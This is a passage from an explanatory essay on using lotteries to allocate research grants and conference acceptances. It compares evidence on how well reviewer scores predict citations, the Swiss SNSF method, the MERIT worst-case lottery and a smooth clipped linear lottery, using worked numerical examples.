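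Wang's data show that reviewers' scores can carry information about later citations even among rejected papers. The study ranked 10,625 papers rejected by a computer science conference between 2017 and 2024 by their later citations, comparing each with others from the same year. It then simulated accepting extra papers, equal in number to 10% of those accepted each year. Papers chosen by average score ranked 6.6 percentile points higher than papers chosen by lottery (95% interval 4.1 to 8.7).

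This doesn't settle the question for grants. Wang drew the lottery from all the rejected papers, whereas the SNSF draws only from the few proposals near the funding line, where differences in score are much smaller. About 30% of the rejected papers had no traceable citation record, and citations are an imperfect measure of quality.

Evidence from grants is more mixed. Wang cites a study of 6,873 American heart, lung and blood grants in which the review ranking barely predicted which grants would produce a highly cited paper. When one grant in a pair produced such a paper and the other did not, the first was ranked higher only 52% of the time. But all these grants were funded, so the study leaves out low-scoring proposals, where scores may be more informative.

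The SNSF's other argument is that experts who have to separate similar proposals may fall back on unconscious biases, for example against risky or interdisciplinary work. This is a good objection to settling close cases by discussion, but a weaker one to settling them by the existing scores, which requires no further discussion. Those scores may also be biased, and a random draw can't help a proposal that bias has already kept out of it. Still, if the likely bias is larger than the gap between two proposals' scores, the gap is a poor reason to prefer one of them.

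Applicants seem to accept limited use of lotteries. Wang cites a New Zealand survey in which applicants to a scheme that used a ballot favoured it by about two to one. In another survey Wang cites, scientists rejected pure lotteries but accepted lotteries held after peer review. The SNSF says that applicants in its pilot generally accepted the results.

### Lotteries based on a partial order

Many funders use a simpler method. They reject proposals below a quality threshold and draw lots among the rest. If A, B and C all pass and there is one award, C has a one-in-three chance of winning it, even though the data show that A is better.

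The 2025 paper by Goldberg and colleagues presents a lottery called MERIT that avoids this. It starts with an interval for each proposal's quality and places one proposal above another only if its whole interval is higher. It never selects a proposal while rejecting one shown to be above it. Within that limit, it sets the chances to maximise the number of truly best proposals that the funder can expect to select under the least favourable compatible order:

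maximise, over all sets of chances, the minimum, over all compatible orders, of the sum of the chances of the top k proposals

For one award among A, B and C, the best item could be A or B, so MERIT gives each of them a 50% chance and C none. Whichever of the two is best, the funder has a 50% chance of picking it. Choosing A outright doesn't guarantee this, because B could be best. But MERIT doesn't take into account that A won 56 of the 100 comparisons, so a funder who accepts the 88% figure would do better to choose A.

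The main disagreement is therefore about whether the funder trusts its probabilities. Goldberg and his co-authors argue that models of reviewers' errors have performed poorly in practice, and that funders usually have no record of true quality to check them against. A funder who agrees with them has a reason to prefer the guarantee, though they also say that a funder with a trustworthy model may simply choose by the model's estimates.

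In simulations using a model like the SNSF's, MERIT selected about as many of the best proposals as the Swiss method did. Under the least favourable order, the expected share of the best proposals selected was up to 19 percentage points higher with MERIT. MERIT is designed to maximise that measure, so this advantage was partly guaranteed.

MERIT and the Swiss method can both lower a proposal's chance of funding when the funder has more money. Add a fourth item, D, to A, B and C, and suppose that A is above C and D while every other pair is unresolved. With one award, A and B each have a 50% chance. With two, A is certain to be among the best two, and the other could be any of B, C and D, so MERIT gives each of them a one-in-three chance. B's chance falls from 50% to 33% because of the extra award. In real data on the 353 Swiss proposals, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some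 proposals' chances under the Swiss method from 75% to about 52%. Goldberg and colleagues can modify MERIT to prevent such drops, but the modified version may lose the worst-case guarantee.

MERIT handled more than 11,000 conference papers in under five minutes on a laptop, but its fast algorithm works only for interval orders. A partial order built from tests of differences can have a structure that no set of intervals produces, as the two separate leagues do. Nobody knows a fast method that solves the same problem for every partial order.

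### Lotteries without sharp boundaries

Drawing lots near a cut-off replaces one boundary with two, one between acceptance and the draw and one between the draw and rejection. Suppose there are two awards. One proposal wins outright, and two others each have a 50% chance of the second. If one reviewer raises a fourth proposal's score by a point, that proposal may enter the draw, and its chance of an award rises from zero to one in three.

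Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, looked for such jumps in the Swiss grant data and in reviews from two computer science conferences. Under both MERIT and the Swiss method, changing one review by one point could shift an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points. They searched for the most disruptive change in each data set, so most single changes would matter less.

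Their alternative, the Clipped Linear Lottery, makes each candidate's chance rise steadily with the score:

chance = slope × score + shift, with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1

The funder chooses the slope, and the shift is whatever makes the chances add up to the number of awards. With two awards, a slope of 2, and four candidates scoring 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the shift is −0.6 and the chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. If the third candidate's score drops to 0.65, the shift becomes −0.55 and the two middle chances become 25% and 75%. As the slope gets steeper, the method moves from something close to a lottery among all the candidates toward ordinary sorting.

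This rule keeps some of the information in the estimates, since a higher score never lowers a candidate's chance of selection. But it relies on the size of score differences, which MERIT was designed to avoid, and it doesn't estimate how uncertain each score is. It can also select one candidate and reject another who is better according to the data. A rule that always respects the order of two very precise and very close scores must switch the whole award when that order reverses, which a smooth rule can't do. The funder has to decide whether respecting the order or avoiding such abrupt switches matters more.
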